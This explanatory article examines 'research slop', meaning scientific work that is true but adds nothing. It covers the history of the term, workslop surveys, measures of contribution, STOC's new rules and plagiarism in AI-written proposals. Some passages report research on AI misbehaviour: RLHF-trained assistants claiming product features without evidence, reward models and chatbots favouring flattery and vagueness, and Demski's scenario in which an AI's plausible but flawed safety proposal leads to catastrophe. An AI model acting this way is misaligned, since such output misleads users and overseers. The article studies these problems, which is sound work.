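# Research slop: scientific output that is low in quality without being false

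## What people mean by slop, workslop and research slop

Research slop is scientific work that looks like a contribution but tells its readers little or nothing new. Every sentence in it may be true. The name comes from "slop", which internet users adopted around 2024 as a word for the low-quality text and images that generative AI produces in bulk. Most of the text comes from large language models, which are programs that learn to predict how a text continues from very large collections of writing. Companies then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. Such a model can write a fluent memo or scientific paper on request, whether or not the person asking has anything to report.

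The fault is easier to see in an office document than in most papers. *Why People Create AI "Workslop"* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) describes an employee at a technology company who noticed that a performance review did not sound like the manager who had supposedly written it. The employee also recognized some of the content, which came from their own self-evaluation. They felt "unvalued and unappreciated" and gave up hope of promotion. Nothing in the account suggests that the review was inaccurate, but a review is meant to show employees how somebody else sees their work, and this one partly repeated the employee's own opinion. A research paper can fail its readers in the same way, and they are less likely to notice because few of them know the earlier literature as well as that employee knew the self-evaluation.

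### From pig feed to word of the year

Merriam-Webster traces "slop" from "soft mud" in the 1700s to food waste in the 1800s and then to rubbish in general, according to DW's *'Slop' chosen as Merriam-Webster's 2025 Word of the Year* (2025). People were also using the word online before generative AI. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, searched archives of the anonymous forum 4chan and found a first use in February 2010. Through the 2010s, posters there applied it to films and other entertainment they thought lazy and all alike. They began applying it to AI pictures once image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney reached the public in 2022.

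By January 2024 the journalist Robert Evans had used the phrase "AI-generated slop" in passing in *Rolling Stone*. O'Toole (2024), in *Word*, collected this use for the American Dialect Society's mailing list. Google's AI summaries then pushed the ordinary search results down the page. One Man and His Blog's *An unstoppable tide of server-generated slop* (2024) records one user's complaint that every search now began with "a wall of LLM slop" (LLM is short for large language model). On 6 May 2024 a poster on X known as deepfates remarked that "slop" was becoming a term of art, the way "spam" had become the term for unwanted email.

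Two days later the programmer Simon Willison took up the comparison on a widely read blog, in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (2024). Willison wrote that not all AI content is slop, just as not all promotional content is spam, and applied the word to content that is mindlessly generated and thrust on people who never asked for it. Willison's example was a Microsoft travel guide, written with AI, that recommended the Ottawa Food Bank to tourists. In *Spam, junk … slop?*, Willison told the *Guardian* that before the term "spam" existed, it wasn't clear to everyone that unwanted marketing messages were bad behaviour, and that "slop" might make the same thing clear about publishing unreviewed AI text.

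Cambridge added an AI sense of "slop" to its dictionary in June 2025. In November, Australia's Macquarie Dictionary picked "AI slop" as its word of the year, and The New Daily's *Macquarie's word of the year is a load of slop* (2025) reported that both the committee and the public vote chose it. Merriam-Webster chose "slop" in December, as did *The Economist*, according to Axios' *"Slop" to the top* (2025). The American Dialect Society followed in January 2026. Zimmer (2026), in *2025 Word of the Year is "slop"*, points out that "AI slop" had been on the society's ballot a year earlier, and that by 2025 the "AI" was no longer needed. Speakers were by then forming compounds like "friend slop" for anything of little value that comes in large quantities. The word has moved partway back to its 4chan sense, which includes slop made by people.

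### What the definitions leave out

Merriam-Webster defines slop as "digital content of low quality" that people produce with AI, usually in quantity. This definition depends mostly on "low quality", which could mean almost anything. Macquarie Dictionary's *Word of the Year 2025 Shortlist* (2025) is more specific, noting that the content often has errors and that the user did not request it.

Visible errors help people recognise bad AI images. When Li and Banks analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments about AI slop, the most commonly mentioned clue was visual, such as a cat with a human torso or a sign reading "expror" instead of "exit". An empty paper is harder to recognise because its spelling and figures look fine and it may contain no errors. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people from fields such as journalism, linguistics and philosophy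 to define slop, in order to break "low quality" into measurable parts.

Quantity is also an unreliable criterion. In *What is AI slop?*, Furze (2026), a writer and consultant on AI in education, objects that it brings to mind article mills and clickbait farms, when plenty of people produce slop one LinkedIn comment at a time. Similarly, a paper can be empty even if its author never writes another.

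*40 posts tagged "slop"*, by Willison, briefly defines slop as AI content that is "both unrequested and unreviewed". You can apply this definition to your own work, because you know whether you read it before you sent it. However, the definition doesn't cover quality. An author can go over every line of an AI draft, check every reference, and still have nothing to report, and the paper would not count as slop. "Unrequested" is even less useful as a criterion in science, where hardly anybody requests a particular paper, including most of the good ones.

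A third definition does not mention AI. In March 2026, Willison (2026) quoted a Bluesky user called Neurotica, who defined slop as whatever "takes more human effort to consume than it took to produce". Furze, in *The Effort Economy of Slop*, explains why this definition seems right. A writer who revises a sentence six times saves every reader some effort, but with generative AI, writing takes almost no effort and the reader has to do the sorting and checking.

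The effort test misclassifies research in both directions. If a model proves an open theorem from a one-line prompt and specialists need two weeks to read the proof, it is slop by Neurotica's definition, even though most mathematicians would be delighted to have it. A paper that somebody spends a year writing by hand isn't slop by the same definition, even if it only restates known results, because it takes just an afternoon to read.

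Furze ran into a version of this problem in three LinkedIn polls that drew about 450 votes between them. Asked what makes slop bad, 54% of voters chose low effort. Over the next week, commenters objected that people can work hard on worthless things and produce good ones quickly, and that readers can't see the effort anyway. Furze then revised the definition to compare the effort of reading with the effort the reader *believes* went into the writing. This is probably an accurate account of how people use the word, but it makes slop a judgement about appearances. Furze accepts that readers can then judge careful AI-assisted writing and a lazy paste the same way. For science the opposite mistake is more worrying, since an empty paper that looks laborious would not count as slop.

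Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, don't try to draw a boundary. They think no definition will cleanly separate slop from everything else, and they offer three features that typical cases share:

- **Superficial competence.** The thing displays a skill that would take real expertise without AI, and there is little substance, craft or intent behind it.
- **Asymmetric effort.** Making it took a simple prompt, where making the same thing without AI would have taken real work.
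- **Mass producibility.** It belongs to a system that can make and circulate such things for a mass audience.

The second feature is easy to confuse with Neurotica's test. As Furze explains, Kommers and colleagues compare the person using AI with a person working without it, while Neurotica compares the producer with the reader.

Kommers and colleagues also refuse to dismiss slop as waste, because they think it meets a demand for content that nobody could otherwise afford to make. One of their examples is scientists who use it to publish "a procession of incremental advances". This is useful to the scientists, but the three features Kommers and colleagues give for slop don't settle whether it is useful to readers. Superficial competence comes closest to describing the problem in research, but applying it requires an independent way to tell whether a paper has substance. The other two features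 concern how the work was produced, which a reader usually has no way of knowing.

### Workslop

Researchers at Stanford's Social Media Lab and at BetterUp Labs, the research arm of a coaching company, named the office variety "workslop" in a September 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article. The term means AI-generated work content that passes for good work but lacks "the substance to meaningfully advance a given task", so the recipient has to do the task. The problem with workslop is that it doesn't do what its recipient needs, which is much closer to the problem with an empty paper than the problem with misspelled signs or talking cats is.

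Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) describes a survey of 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States. 40% had come across workslop in the previous month, and they reported spending an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes on each instance. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"* gives a slightly lower figure of 1 hour and 51 minutes, based on 1,004 respondents. It puts this at about 20 minutes more than the work would have taken if the sender had done it.

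These figures may not be right, because they are all recipients' own estimates and the survey question was loosely worded. *Is there an AI workslop problem?* (Collins, 2025) reproduces the question, which asked about work "that you believe is AI-generated" and that looks complete but is unhelpful, is low in quality "and/or" seems short on effort. Respondents therefore had to guess whether AI was involved, and a useful document would count if it merely seemed short on effort.

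Collins makes two more good objections. The survey didn't cover what these colleagues would have sent without AI, and people who send slop with a chatbot may well have sent it before they had one. It also left out the good AI-assisted work that respondents received. Without those comparisons, the survey can't show that AI made anybody less productive, though it does show that many office workers recognise the description.

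The cost estimates deserve the least trust. BetterUp puts the cost at $186 per employee per month, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. But $186 a month for 10,000 people comes to about $22 million a year. The two figures are consistent only if the $186 applies just to the four in ten who received workslop. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* presents these costs alongside a pitch for the company's "Human Transformation Platform". BetterUp sells coaching, so it has an obvious interest in workslop being a large and expensive problem that coaching might fix. BetterUp's *Workslop* describes later rounds that had reached nearly 2,300 workers in the US, Canada and the UK by March 2026, and 44% of the Canadians had received workslop in the past month. That result is similar, but it comes from the same research partnership and doesn't address Collins's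 objections.

Estimates of how many people send workslop differ. Niederhoffer and colleagues report that 53% of respondents admitted that at least some of the AI-generated work they sent was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality. Axios reports that 18% of people who use AI at work admitted to sending such work. The difference may depend on how much bad work a person has to admit to before being counted.

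### How the word reached research

A paper takes a longer route to its readers than a memo does. Researchers often begin by posting a preprint, a manuscript put on a public server before peer review. Shaib and colleagues posted their study of slop this way, with the label "Preprint. Under Review". In peer review, a journal or conference sends the manuscript to a few specialists, usually anonymous and unpaid, who judge whether it is sound and whether it adds enough to be worth publishing.

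In machine learning, the field that builds language models, the most sought-after venues are yearly conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. Authors submit complete papers by a deadline. Several reviewers score each paper, the authors reply, and a more senior researcher considers both before recommending acceptance or rejection. An accepted paper counts as a full publication, and researchers' careers depend on how many they have. The reviewers are in roughly the same position as the office worker who received the hollow memo, but they have a stack of papers to review in a few weeks.

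*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of how developers talk about the burden of reviewing AI slop, applies Kommers and colleagues' three features to software. It describes the problem as acute in open-source projects, where maintainers must read code contributed by others.

In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, "slop" took on a more serious meaning. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (Demski, February 2025) discusses an argument by a fellow researcher, John Wentworth, about how AI might lead to catastrophe without any AI plotting against anyone. In this scenario, a laboratory builds a system good enough to speed up research and asks it how to make a far more powerful successor safe. The system produces slop, a proposal that looks fine at first glance but does not work. The laboratory cannot safely test the proposal by building the successor, because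 a failed test could be fatal. It builds the successor believing that it has a solution, and discovers the flaw only when it is too late to prevent the catastrophe.

Demski's evidence was personal experience with the models of the time. When asked for a proof, they would return something plausible that, on close reading, assumed what it was supposed to prove. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled Demski for a while, and the holes in o1's proofs took longer to find. Those models are now out of date, but the worry that training can make output more convincing faster than it makes it correct doesn't depend on any particular model. In mathematics, as Demski notes, one can ask for a version of the proof that a computer can check and count it as a failure if the model can't supply one, but no such checker exists for a proposal to make a superintelligence safe.

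One commenter replied that "AI that produces slop" is nearly a synonym for AI that doesn't work very well. If the system's safety ideas merely sound good, the commenter asked, why would its ideas for improving itself be any better, and how would the dangerous successor ever get built? Demski answered that a laboratory can quickly test whether a change improves a system in the short run and throw out the changes that don't. Long-run effects are harder to check, so slop survives there. This seems right, and it applies well beyond alignment, because bad work piles up where checking it is slow or expensive.

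Demski, however, uses "slop" for work that looks right but is wrong. A checker that caught every false step would still pass a paper that is true but adds nothing. The definition for research therefore has to be based on contribution, meaning what a paper adds to what its readers already knew or could do. Research slop is research output that has the form of a contribution but adds little or nothing, whether or not its statements are true.

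That definition deliberately leaves out AI, because people wrote empty papers long before machines could help. Scientific American likens today's slop to the hack writing of London's Grub Street in the eighteenth century. The definition also leaves out prose style. Universal Prior's *On slop* argues that the word conflates bad thinking with the recognisable manner of AI writing, and only bad thinking makes a paper empty. Oh and colleagues (2026) use a narrower term, "scientific slop", for breakdowns in how the reasoning connects across a paper.

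Awkwardly, whether a work counts as research slop under this definition depends on who is reading it. A clear account of a standard method can teach a student a great deal even if a specialist learns nothing from it. It becomes research slop when its author presents it to specialists as a finding.

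## How a paper can be true and still contribute nothing

Because contribution depends on a paper's readers, a reviewer can't establish it just by checking for false statements. A paper has to meet at least four conditions to contribute, and it can fail any of them without containing a false sentence:

1. It has to be new to its readers. A 2026 paper might show, with careful experiments, that language models do better at arithmetic when they write out their intermediate steps. People who work on language models have known this for years.
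2. It has to rule something out. A paper might conclude that the effect of class size on learning "depends on context". Smaller classes could help young children a lot and teenagers not at all, or the other way round, and the conclusion would still hold.
3. Its evidence has to bear on the claim. Suppose a company has a training method that really does make a chatbot more honest, and the only evidence in its paper is that users found the new chatbot friendlier. Both statements are true, but readers have no more reason to believe in the honesty than they had before.
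4. Somebody has to be able to use it. A researcher could count how often the letter "e" occurs in the test questions of a popular benchmark. The count would be new, exact and correct, and it is hard to imagine what anyone would do with it.

"Use" has a broad meaning here. A historian who revises an account of a war because of a result has used it, and so has a chemist who drops a planned experiment. Mathematicians studied prime numbers for two thousand years before anybody built encryption on them, so a reviewer who can't think of an application hasn't shown that there is none. It is a much worse sign if the authors can't name anyone who would want the result.

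### Vacuous claims

A vacuous claim rules out almost nothing that its readers thought possible. A quick test is to deny the claim and ask whether anyone would defend the denial. For example, the denial of "communication plays a role in team performance" is "communication plays no role in team performance". Nobody believes that, so the original claim was hardly worth making.

Vacuous claims tend to use the same few phrases, such as "may", "has potential", "in some settings" and "depends on a range of factors", but whether a hedged claim is vacuous depends on what its readers already believed. "This painkiller may cause liver failure" would alarm doctors who had thought the risk was close to zero. In mathematics, showing that at least one exception exists can be enough to refute a famous conjecture.

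Readers also tend to mistake a vacuous claim for a stronger one. "Sleep plays a role in depression" sounds as if somebody has found a major cause of depression. If a critic objects, the authors can say they meant only the literal claim, which is almost impossible to refute.

Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, offers a way to put a number on all this. If readers give a claim probability p before they open the paper, then learning that it is true gives them

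information = −log₂ p

measured in bits. One bit is what you get from learning how a fair coin landed. A claim that readers held at 0.99 yields about 0.015 bits, and a claim they held at 0.2 yields about 2.3 bits. For unrelated claims the amounts add up, so a paper with a hundred unrelated claims at 0.99 delivers about 1.5 bits in total, which is less than the single claim at 0.2.

These figures assume that readers end up certain. If the evidence only raises the probability they give the claim from 0.2 to 0.6, they gain log₂(0.6/0.2), or about 1.6 bits. If the evidence is irrelevant to the claim, the probability stays at 0.2 and they gain nothing.

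A surprising result can still contribute nothing, because random facts are surprising too. Readers have a one in a million chance of guessing the last six digits of the serial number on the authors' computer, so printing them in the paper would give readers about 20 bits of information, over eight times as much as the 2.3-bit finding. Similarly, an accuracy of 81.3742% is thousands of times harder to guess than 81%, but the extra digits don't help anyone.

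In practice, nobody knows p. Authors rarely ask their readers for forecasts before publishing, and two specialists may disagree about what was obvious. The formula is therefore more useful for reasoning than for measuring. Automatic measures of density, such as the ones in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, rely partly on how predictable the words are. This differs from how predictable the claim is, because an author can put a platitude in unusual words.

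### An invented abstract, line by line

Consider an invented abstract about programming lessons, and suppose that every sentence in it is true:

> Feedback plays a crucial role in how students learn to program. We present AdaptHint, a flexible framework that uses large language models to give feedback tailored to individual learners. In an experiment with 240 students, AdaptHint showed promising results across several measures of learning. We find that its effectiveness depends on factors such as prior experience and the timing of feedback. These results highlight the potential of adaptive feedback and open up new directions for research.

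The opening sentence fails the denial test, since nobody thinks that feedback is irrelevant to learning.

The sentence about AdaptHint is surprising in the strict sense because no reader could have guessed the name, but the serial number was surprising in the same way. A reader can't tell from "flexible" and "tailored" how the system chooses a hint, so they wouldn't know how to start building one.

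"Promising results across several measures" could describe a large gain, a small gain that might be luck, or gains on three measures and losses on four others. The only specific detail, 240 students, is the size of the experiment, not its outcome.

The sentence about prior experience and timing, which looks the most like a finding, provides only about 0.015 bits of information, because any teacher would already have given a probability of 0.99 to the claim that these things matter somehow. It leaves out what the teacher doesn't know, which is whether hints should come early or late, and for whom.

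The sentence about the potential of adaptive feedback could have followed almost any result, including a failure blamed on an early version of the software.

The same experiment could have led to this abstract:

> We randomly assigned 240 first-year programming students to get hints from a language model either as soon as their code failed or ten minutes later. On a test without hints a week later, the students who had waited for hints solved 61% of the problems, and the others solved 48% (95% confidence interval for the difference: 6 to 20 points). The difference came from students who had never programmed before. For the rest, we found no benefit from waiting.

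A teacher who believed in quick hints, and gave the delay a 0.2 chance of working better, can get up to 2.3 bits of information from the result and act on it by setting a timer. Another researcher can repeat the experiment and find that the result was wrong, which nobody could do with the first abstract.

If numbers like these already exist for the first abstract, adding them can repair the paper in an afternoon. Otherwise, editing won't help, and a language model asked to make the abstract more specific will have to invent the details.

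### Slop and bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1988), in *On Bullshit*, describes something similar to the empty paper: speech or writing from somebody who doesn't care whether it is true. Unlike a bullshitter, a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* reproduces a passage in which Frankfurt points out that bullshit "need not be false", but that bullshitters always misrepresent their "enterprise", meaning what they are up to. Evans (2023), in *Harry Frankfurt's warning*, quotes Frankfurt's line that the essence of bullshit is "not that it is false but that it is phony".

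This fits an empty paper that looks like a report of a finding but whose author only wanted to add a line to a CV. But many empty papers have sincere authors. A student can work for a year, care about getting everything right, and believe that "it depends on context" is a discovery. The resulting paper is slop but not bullshit. Conversely, a scientist who is indifferent to the truth, and runs a proper experiment only because the journal demands one, may still publish something that readers needed.

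Frankfurt's definition is about the writer's state of mind, while research slop is about what readers get from the text. In Prospect's account of the exchange, the philosopher G. A. Cohen objected to the focus on state of mind because he thought an honest and conscientious writer can still produce discourse that is "by nature unclarifiable". Frankfurt replied that Cohen had never defined "clear", and that a text may seem obscure because it is original and complex.

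Cohen's approach is better suited to identifying research slop because it judges the text, but it looks for the wrong fault, unclear writing. Obscure writing can hide an empty claim, but a claim can also be clear and empty, as in "feedback plays a crucial role in how students learn to program."

The Language Log post takes its title from a 2024 paper by Hicks, Humphries and Slater, who apply Frankfurt's idea to language models. They distinguish "hard bullshit", which is meant to mislead the audience about the speaker's motives, from "soft bullshit", which requires only indifference to truth, so a model can produce it even if it has no motives. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, agrees that models can bullshit by answering factual questions without first assessing whether the answer is true, but argues that they can avoid this with appropriate guardrails.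 Removing the indifference wouldn't eliminate slop, because a model that checked every sentence for truth could still write the AdaptHint abstract.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned indifference to truth into a number. They estimate the probability p that a model gives to a statement, using a multiple-choice question, and record whether the model then claims that the statement is true (y = 1) or false (y = 0). Over many statements they compute the correlation r between p and y. Their Bullshit Index is

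BI = 1 − |r|

When a model's claims match its beliefs, r is near 1 and the index is near 0. The index is also near 0 for a consistent liar, whose r is near −1, because a liar's claims depend on beliefs just as closely. An index near 1 means that the model's claims have little to do with its beliefs.

The index can't identify empty claims. If a model is nearly certain that "performance may depend on several factors" and affirms it, its claim matches its belief, so the index scores it favorably. If a set of statements contains only affirmations, as most papers do, the claim variable y never varies and its correlation with belief is undefined.

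Liang and colleagues also sort bullshit into four main categories, which are more useful here. "Empty rhetoric" is fluent text with no factual or actionable insight, so it is largely the same as the vacuous claim. "Weasel words" are vague qualifiers that avoid any firm statement, and they often make a claim vacuous. An "unverified claim" fails the evidence condition. "Paltering" means using true statements to mislead, such as advertising a fund's past returns while leaving out the risks. Paltering can involve real information but leads readers to a wrong conclusion, whereas slop usually leaves their beliefs unchanged.

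### Why language models write empty sentences

This happens partly because models first learn to predict text, which favours wording that fits many documents. "Further research is needed" fits thousands of papers, while "61% against 48%" fits very few. If the person asking for a paper supplies no results, a general sentence is the safest continuation, because a specific one would have to be invented. Models can use whatever numbers they are given, but a person with no results can still easily get a paper that contains none.

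Companies then train the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Liang and colleagues tested what this does to a small Llama model acting as a shopping assistant. When the assistant had no information about whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before RLHF aimed at customer satisfaction, and in 84.5% afterwards. Its Bullshit Index rose by about 0.29. Empty rhetoric rose by 39.8% in the shopping scenarios, but by only about 9.4% on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios.

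Empty rhetoric had no meaningful effect on how well the shoppers chose, whereas paltering made their choices much worse. This makes sense in a shop, where the customer needs one fact and can ignore the fluff around it. But a scientist can spend an afternoon reading a twenty-page paper only to find that it contains no such fact, and the study didn't measure that lost time.

The figures for the four categories are rough. OpenAI's o3-mini assigned the labels, and it matched the majority of human judges 70% to 90% of the time, but the judges hardly agreed with each other. Their agreement coefficient was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The Llama models are also old now, and training purely for immediate satisfaction is an extreme case.

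Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied an earlier stage, the preference models used to train chatbots. People can't compare every answer a chatbot gives in training, so developers train these models to predict which answers people would choose. If a preference model scores bad answers highly, the chatbot learns to give them. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness.

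For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to a question to exaggerate that feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite with the original, meant that any side effects of rewriting should affect both versions. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The experiment covered four reward models, which are preference models that score answers for training, and three commercial chatbots acting as judges.

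Across the five features, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of comparisons, and in over half for vagueness and jargon. Reward models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the one with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. On average, people were slightly less likely to choose an answer with one of these features (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model, which was supposed to predict people's choices, was more likely to choose it (+0.36).

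The gap between the models' preferences and people's varied. Reward models preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time, and people liked them about as much. Reward models were also close to people on sycophancy, but commercial chatbots picked the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people.

The vagueness test is the most relevant to research, because 78 of its 100 questions were human-written questions about natural language processing research. One asked how researchers have studied the generation of clarification questions. The vague answer described this as a "multifaceted research area" and had headings such as "Diverse Applications" and "Prospective Trajectories". The other answer made fewer claims and gave more technical detail. People preferred the detailed answer, but the preference model chose the vague one. These people were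 three of the study's authors, who knew the test's purpose, so the comparison would be stronger with outside specialists.

The bias toward these features may come partly from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 human comparisons, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people picked it 54.4% of the time. The models seem to have greatly amplified slight preferences like this. Bharadwaj and colleagues partly corrected the bias by taking pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, adding it to the losing answer, and training the reward models to keep rejecting that answer. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, with almost no loss on a general test of reward models. The 3.4-point drop for length could easily be due to chance.

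These results make it plausible that preference training pushes models towards slop, at least for models from 2025. They don't show it directly, since nobody in the study trained a chatbot with these reward models and then asked it to write a paper.

### When a computer has checked the proof

The difference between truth and contribution is clearest in mathematics, because a computer can verify that a result is true. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI writes a proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows. If the proof passes, the theorem as written is correct, and the only remaining question about its truth is whether the formal statement matches the one people care about.

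A theorem can be true, new and specific without being worth proving. A program could add pairs of fifty-digit numbers that nobody had added before, and the proof checker Lean could verify every sum as a theorem. Each theorem would be new and would rule out every other answer to that sum, but nobody would have a reason to read it.

A proof can also contribute a lot even when the theorem surprises nobody. Most computer scientists already believe that P is not equal to NP, which means roughly that some puzzles are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. A reader who gave this a probability of 0.99 would get about 0.015 bits from learning that it is true, yet a proof would be one of the greatest results in the field. Researchers want to know why such puzzles are hard and hope to use the proof's ideas elsewhere. Both require somebody to understand the proof, and a certificate from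 Lean doesn't help much with that.

The work of understanding and explaining a proof can come after the proof itself. OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz then studied the proof closely with the model GPT-6 Astra and with colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. She went on to give whiteboard talks explaining it to other specialists. The proof was already a contribution before this work, but the field could do more with it afterwards.

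The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because of papers whose authors may not understand them. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives the reasoning of its 99-member program committee. AI tools have made it much easier to produce a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem or why anybody studies it. People who do this probably couldn't answer questions after a talk, and the conference exists partly so that researchers can learn from each other. The committee also expected a flood of submissions, many of them mediocre. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) also lists "polished mediocrity" among the risks of handing research tasks to AI agents.

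STOC now limits each author to five submissions. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use language models if they disclose it. Authors must also upload a video of 20 to 30 minutes. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require an author to appear on screen and explain why the results are interesting, what the key ideas are and what was difficult. The author may use AI to help with the slides but must give the talk in person.

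The video is a reasonable test of whether authors understand their work, but not of whether the work contributes anything. An author can understand a dull theorem perfectly. The committee's main example, a paper that solves an important open problem, is a contribution even if its author can't explain it, because other people can study the proof.

The committee's explanation treats the paper as the main thing that reviewers evaluate, but the video instructions let them reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. Rejecting papers this way is defensible for a conference with limited speaking slots, but it would be a bad way to decide what belongs in the literature.

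STOC's *Call for Papers* requires authors to explain within the first twelve pages why their paper matters given earlier work, in terms that theorists outside the specialty can follow. The committee may reject papers whose main ideas are too hard to find. These rules make authors responsible for showing their contribution, though a language model can help them make a persuasive case.

It's too early to tell whether the rules work, because authors won't hear the decisions until February 2027. They didn't keep submissions down. The previous two conferences had about 800 submissions each, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, perhaps many more without the new rules. STOC lists 1,665. The organisers of FOCS, the field's other leading conference, are also considering changes. In *FOCS community survey*, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio ask researchers which of the conference's traditional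 goals should remain a priority, and one of the options is spreading "scientific results and understanding".

### Replications, null results and surveys

Replications, null results and literature surveys are some of the most useful things that scientists publish. A contribution has to be new to its readers, but they can still learn from an experiment that somebody has done before. Suppose readers think that a well-known psychological effect has a 60% chance of holding up in a large replication. A success gives them about 0.7 bits of information and a failure about 1.3 bits, so they can expect to gain nearly one bit from the replication. If they had been 99% sure of a success, they could expect only about 0.08 bits.

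A null result, meaning that researchers looked for an effect and didn't find one, can be worth even more. If specialists gave a drug an 80% chance of working, a convincing null result gives them 2.3 bits of information and spares patients a useless treatment. But a null result from a trial with twelve patients isn't convincing, because such a small trial would probably miss a moderate benefit. The researchers could truthfully report that they found no significant effect, and readers would learn hardly anything about the drug.

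It is harder to show that a survey contributes something new, since every claim in it may come from an earlier paper. But few readers of a survey covering three hundred papers have read them all, and a good survey can draw conclusions that no single paper supports, such as that a treatment worked only in studies with fewer than fifty people. It can also save a newcomer months of reading. A survey that just summarises the three hundred abstracts in turn contributes much less, and one that says little more than that the research area is multifaceted contributes nothing.

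These papers can openly repeat earlier work and still be worth reading. A replication that hides what it repeats is much less useful, because readers won't know to compare it with the original.

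## Existing results reworded as new work

A paper can hide what it repeats in several ways, and they get harder to spot as the wording moves away from the original. Suppose somebody has already published the experiment on programming hints described above, in which students who waited ten minutes for a hint did better a week later. Later authors could draw on it like this:

1. Copied text. They reprint the old abstract.
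2. Paraphrase. They write that "learners who received help after a pause outperformed those who received it at once".
3. Renamed method. They introduce "Reflective Latency Scaffolding", a system that withholds "cognitive cues" for ten minutes.
4. Recombination. They add the ten-minute wait to another team's method of choosing hints from a student's past mistakes.
5. Small advance. They try waits of five, ten and twenty minutes, and find that the benefit is gone at twenty.

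A work stops being a contribution roughly where a reader who knows its sources could have predicted everything in it. Such a reader learns nothing from a copy, a paraphrase or a renamed method, but does learn something from a small advance, even if most of the paper is old. A recombination of earlier results may or may not add something. Suppose one paper found that a wait helps and another found that better-chosen hints help. If a third paper combines them and finds that each helps as much as it did alone, most readers of the first two would have guessed the result. A finding that the wait stops helping once the hints are well chosen would be new, because readers could not have learned it from either paper.

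Whether a paper credits its sources is separate from whether it contributes anything new. An author who tests the ten-minute wait on medical students without citing the original has plagiarised by passing off somebody else's idea as their own, but readers still learn how medical students respond. Rewording the original with full citation isn't plagiarism, but it contributes nothing new.

### Thirteen suspicious experts

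*All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) investigated how much AI-generated research is old work in new words. Earlier studies had asked experts to score ideas for novelty. In the largest, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), the AI's ideas scored higher than people's. Gupta and Pruthi instead told 13 experts to presume plagiarism and look for the source.

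The experts examined 50 documents. Thirty-six were new research proposals that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote using Si and colleagues' code, on 12 topics the experts had named as their specialties. Claude wrote five proposals per topic, and an expert picked three. Another four were proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples. The last ten were showcase papers by The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine learning experiments and writes them up. When an expert gave a document 4 or 5 out of 5 for similarity, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the source paper's authors to ask whether they agreed.

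| Score | Meaning | Documents | Confirmed by source authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Method matches one or two earlier papers step for step | 9 (18%) | 7 (14%) |
| 4 | Much of the method mixes two or three earlier papers | 9 (18%) | 5 (10%) |
| 3 | Decent similarity, no exact match | 16 (32%) | |
| 2 | Slight resemblance | 14 (28%) | |
| 1 | Completely original | 2 (4%) | |

Gupta and Pruthi count scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism. By this standard, 24% of the documents are plagiarized, or 36% including the cases in which they couldn't reach the source authors.

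The experts were somewhat too quick to accuse. Source authors ruled on 18 of their accusations and upheld 12, lowering the other six to a 2 or a 3. This isn't surprising, because the experts had been told the study's hypothesis and asked to help support it. They could also pick the three proposals whose sources were easiest to find. Source authors confirmed matches for seven of the 36 new proposals that the experts picked (19%). If the 24 that nobody picked had no matches, the rate across all 60 would be 12%. Source authors also confirmed matches for five of the 14 showcase documents (36%), but the experts' picking can't explain that rate because the systems' own developers had chosen those documents.

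A bigger gap is that nobody checked human proposals in the same way. PhD students also rework known methods, and a determined expert might find sources for many of their ideas. The study is good evidence that AI proposals from 2024 often repeated earlier work, but it can't show that they did so more often than human proposals.

A score of 4 also covers recombinations of existing work, which may or may not contain anything new to readers. The 14% with a step-for-step match is therefore the safer figure for judging contribution.

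### One matched pair

One of Si and colleagues' example proposals, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", describes a way to estimate how unsure a language model is about an answer. Gupta and Pruthi's experts matched it to a method already published in *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023). Both methods rely on the observation that a model that gives the same answer every time is more likely to be right than one whose answers vary.

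| Step | Lin and colleagues | The AI proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sample several answers to one question | Generate "diverse solution attempts" |
| 2 | Score how similar each pair of answers is | "Cross-evaluate" the attempts for consistency and mutual support |
| 3 | Put the scores in a weighted adjacency matrix, which describes a network of answers | Build a "resonance graph", a network of attempts |
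| 4 | Compute uncertainty from how strongly the answers connect | Compute a "resonance score" from connectivity and centrality |
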